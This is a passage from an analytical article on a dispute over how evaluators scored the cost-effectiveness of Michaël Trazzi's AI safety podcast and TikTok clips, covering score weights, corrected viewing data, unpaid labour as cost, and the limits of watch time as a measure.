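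These were the two scores in dispute. Abramovitch and Chen gave Trazzi's YouTube channel 0.2, and Trazzi thought it deserved 2.7. They also disagreed about his TikTok clips:

| Channel | Abramovitch and Chen's score | Trazzi's score (Qa × Qf × Qm) |
|---|---|---|
| *The Inside View* on YouTube | 0.2 | 6 × 0.45 × 1 = 2.7 |
| TikTok | 0.1 | 3 × 0.45 × 0.75 = 1.0 |

### Was 0.2 a fair score for the YouTube channel?

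Trazzi chose an audience score of 6 because the evaluators had given other technical podcasts the same score. He also noted that advertisers paid about $14.80 per thousand views on his channel, which seemed near the top of the US range, although he took that range from the first website he found. He scored fidelity at 0.45, an average of about 0.5 for technical interviews and 0.4 for less technical ones. He gave himself the maximum score for the message because he publishes what he wants people to hear.

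A donor with other priorities might give the message less than full marks, but even at 0.5 the total would be 1.35, nearly seven times the evaluators' figure.

He also pointed out that his second most watched video was an interview with Robert Miles, whose own channel scored 60 times higher, and that the podcast *Cognitive Revolution*, which scored 12 times higher, had republished his interview with Owain Evans. These examples make such large gaps hard to believe, though they do not prove that the scores should be equal, because the same conversation can be worth more on a channel with a better audience.

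Neel Nanda, a former guest on the podcast, agreed with Trazzi about YouTube. Nanda called 0.2 "pretty unreasonable" and out of line with the other channels, guessing that many viewers of such a niche channel were already interested in AI safety. Nanda was much less impressed by TikTok and thought 0.1 might be reasonable there.

Abramovitch replied that people should enter their own weights, and that everyone except Miles had scored below 0.5 for fidelity because Miles was the standard. He also argued that clips of other people's podcasts do not convey a message well and that short videos attract a worse audience. These are reasons for a low TikTok score, but they do not explain why a channel of long original interviews should score only 0.2.

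Trazzi first gave his TikTok clips a fidelity score of 0.9. Nanda objected that most people would see them while idly scrolling. Trazzi answered that 15.5% of viewers had finished his most popular clip, but he halved the score to 0.45 after noticing that the evaluators had given *Cognitive Revolution* only 0.5.

### The TikTok figures

The TikTok dispute was also about data. Abramovitch and Chen first listed 18 viewer minutes per dollar, based on a cost of $24,000, which implies about 430,000 minutes of viewing. Trazzi's own total of 4,150,000 minutes was almost ten times as high. Abramovitch thought the cost should be slightly higher, at $26,000, and Trazzi accepted this for the recalculation:

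4,150,000 minutes ÷ $26,000 ≈ 160 viewer minutes per dollar

Mox, a San Francisco workspace that has advertised a fellowship for AI safety video creators, puts the return on such videos at about 120 viewer minutes per dollar. Trazzi's clips appeared to do far worse than that under the original figure, but appear to do better under the corrected one.

The corrected figure still depends on the quality score. With a score of 0.1, it falls to 16 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar, below the 24 that Abramovitch and Chen estimated for a Super Bowl advertisement, excluding production costs. With Trazzi's score of 1.0, it stays at about 160, within their range for good channels.

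Trazzi and Abramovitch disagreed about who was responsible for the error. Abramovitch said he had sent a private message asking for viewer minutes, received view counts instead, and estimated the minutes from the average clip length and the share watched. Trazzi said that watch time is hard to find on TikTok, that he had been away from his laptop, and that Abramovitch had not followed up. Trazzi had also offered to help with the first draft if they delayed publication. Chen said they had little time for the project and preferred to publish early and take corrections in public.

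Like Trazzi's data, Robert Miles's needed correcting. Miles replied that the evaluators had overestimated his funding by a factor of 3.3 and left out his popular videos for Computerphile. By his calculation, they had underestimated his cost-effectiveness by a factor of at least 12. Chen responded that their cost figure for Miles was also meant to include income he had given up, which accounts for some of the difference.

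### Should unpaid work count as a cost?

At first Trazzi counted only the $8,000 he had earned for four weeks of work under the Manifund grant, and calculated a return of 389 minutes per dollar. Abramovitch counted all 13 weeks since the first clip, including those Trazzi had worked unpaid, at the $2,000 a week Trazzi had requested. Abramovitch had treated the other channels the same way.

Abramovitch counted unpaid time as a cost because the person could be doing something else. He added that unpaid work rarely lasts, and that if that time were left out, creators could improve their results for a while by not paying themselves. This is a good argument when comparing channels, because a creator is not more efficient merely because they live on savings instead of taking a salary.

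A donor deciding what to fund next needs to estimate how much more the creator will make with the money than without it. A donation might add very little if Trazzi would have posted the clips anyway, however many people watched them, but it might be responsible for nearly all of them if he would otherwise have gone back to engineering.

The same problem would arise with a grant from 2022. Suppose the LTFF had paid $10,000 towards episodes that took $40,000 worth of work. Dividing the whole audience by $10,000 would make the grant look four times as cost-effective as the podcast itself, even if Trazzi would have recorded every episode without it.

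### What watch time leaves out

Abramovitch and Chen's formula gives the hundredth minute a person watches the same value as the first. Michael Dickens, commenting on their post, thought the first minute was worth far more and recalculated the results using views per dollar. By that measure, *The Inside View* scored 7, the same as Robert Miles's channel, while Trazzi's TikTok came first with 217. Jeff Kaufman similarly suspected that short videos had done badly only because of the chosen measure.

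Abramovitch doubted that the value of extra minutes fell so steeply, and asked when anyone had last acted on a video of a minute or less. He would rather have five or six million people watch an hour than 100 million watch two minutes. His preference seems reasonable if the aim is to persuade people to change careers, which he thought often took one to three years of contact with the ideas, though a short clip may be enough just to make people aware of the risk.

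Another commenter, lilly, made the more basic objection that viewer minutes have no value in themselves, and compared counting them to counting the bednets a charity has handed out instead of the malaria cases it has prevented. Trazzi made the related point that watch time alone doesn't measure how often videos lead viewers to act. He cited a video by the YouTube channel Siliconversations that urged people to write to their representatives and led to about 2,000 emails from 80,000 views. A collaboration between the campaign group ControlAI and a much larger channel, Rational Animations, produced fewer emails.

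However, emails would be a poor measure of *The Inside View*, because most of its interviews do not ask the audience to do anything. Its value may depend on a few listeners who decide to work on AI safety or choose a better research problem, which was also Bergal's argument for funding AXRP. An episode with 700 plays could be worth more than a clip with a million views if it helped one capable researcher enter the field. The audience score is meant to account for this, but it is a guess about the average viewer, and the average is weak evidence of whether a few people changed their plans.

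The comparison also covered only YouTube and TikTok, so it did not count people who heard *The Inside View* on podcast apps. Abramovitch planned to look at audio later.

An evaluator could look for evidence that the podcast changed careers by asking people in AI safety jobs and training programmes what first interested them, what else influenced them and how much later they would have joined the field without it. If five researchers said it had brought them in a year earlier, and the episodes had cost $40,000, each extra year of research would have cost $8,000. If each researcher gave equal credit to three other influences, that figure would rise to $32,000. Either figure would be easier to compare with other grants than viewer minutes, though people's memories of why they chose a career are not very reliable.

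Abramovitch did use some evidence of this kind for Robert Miles. He asked about 50 people, mostly visitors to Mox and a local social event, to name AI safety YouTubers. Miles was the first name that came up, and three people said they worked in AI safety because of his videos. Partly for this reason, Abramovitch gave Miles's audience a score of 12. Trazzi replied that he too had met "quite a few people" who discovered AI safety through his podcast, some of them at AI safety organisations or in MATS, a research training programme. He had not counted them, and he mentioned them only after Abramovitch and Chen published their scores.
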